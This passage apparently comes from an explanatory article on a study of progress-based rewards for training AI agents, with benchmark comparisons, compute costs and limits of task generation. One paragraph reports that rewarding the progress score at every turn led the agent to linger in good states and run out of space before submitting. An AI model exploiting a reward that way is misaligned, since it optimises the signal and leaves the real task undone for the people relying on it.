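| Completion and the progress score itself at every turn | 9.7 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Completion and the change in progress | 9.0 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 |

Training with a reward only for completion brought no improvement, while the progress reward raised the average score by 0.04. Hu and colleagues report an 83% gain in tasks solved, but this amounts to one extra task. They list only one random seed for their training runs, so it's unclear how much the results would differ if the training were repeated.

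Rewarding the agent with the progress score itself at every turn produced an equally good average score. But it repeatedly rewarded the agent for staying in a good state, and more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted anything.

A training step with the completion reward took nearly twice as much computation as one with the progress reward, because the program had to keep replacing groups in which all the rewards were equal. If both runs had the same number of steps, the progress reward produced better results with about half the computation, and its lead would probably have been wider if both runs had used the same amount.

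Model size may explain part of the result. DeepSeek's smaller models also failed to improve with an outcome-only reward, even on mathematics, although its larger ones did improve. Hu and colleagues say that progress rewards had a greater advantage with the 27-billion-parameter model, but their comparison table covers only the small one.

After training with the progress reward on all 1,170 tasks, the larger model solved 5 of the 18 test tasks at least once, up from 3. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, also solved 5, each on every attempt. Across all attempts, Astra succeeded 28% of the time and the trained model 16%.

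Some of the improvement carried over to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a separate benchmark of command-line tasks. On 18 of its tasks, the trained model's single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger open model, rose from 29% to 37% with the same training. Given five attempts, it solved no more tasks than before, so it had mainly become more reliable at tasks it could already do. In all these results, the models were trained with both new tasks and a new reward, so the reward's contribution can't be separated from that of the tasks.

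The method needs a complete answer before the task exists. Hu and colleagues therefore left out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that depend on live online services, because they could not fix the right result in advance. Coding agents wrote the programs that generate the tasks, and the researchers reviewed each specification. A program can produce another task of the same kind in about 30 seconds, but every new kind of work needs a new program. The method cannot measure an agent's progress on original research, because nobody has a hidden answer to compare it with.
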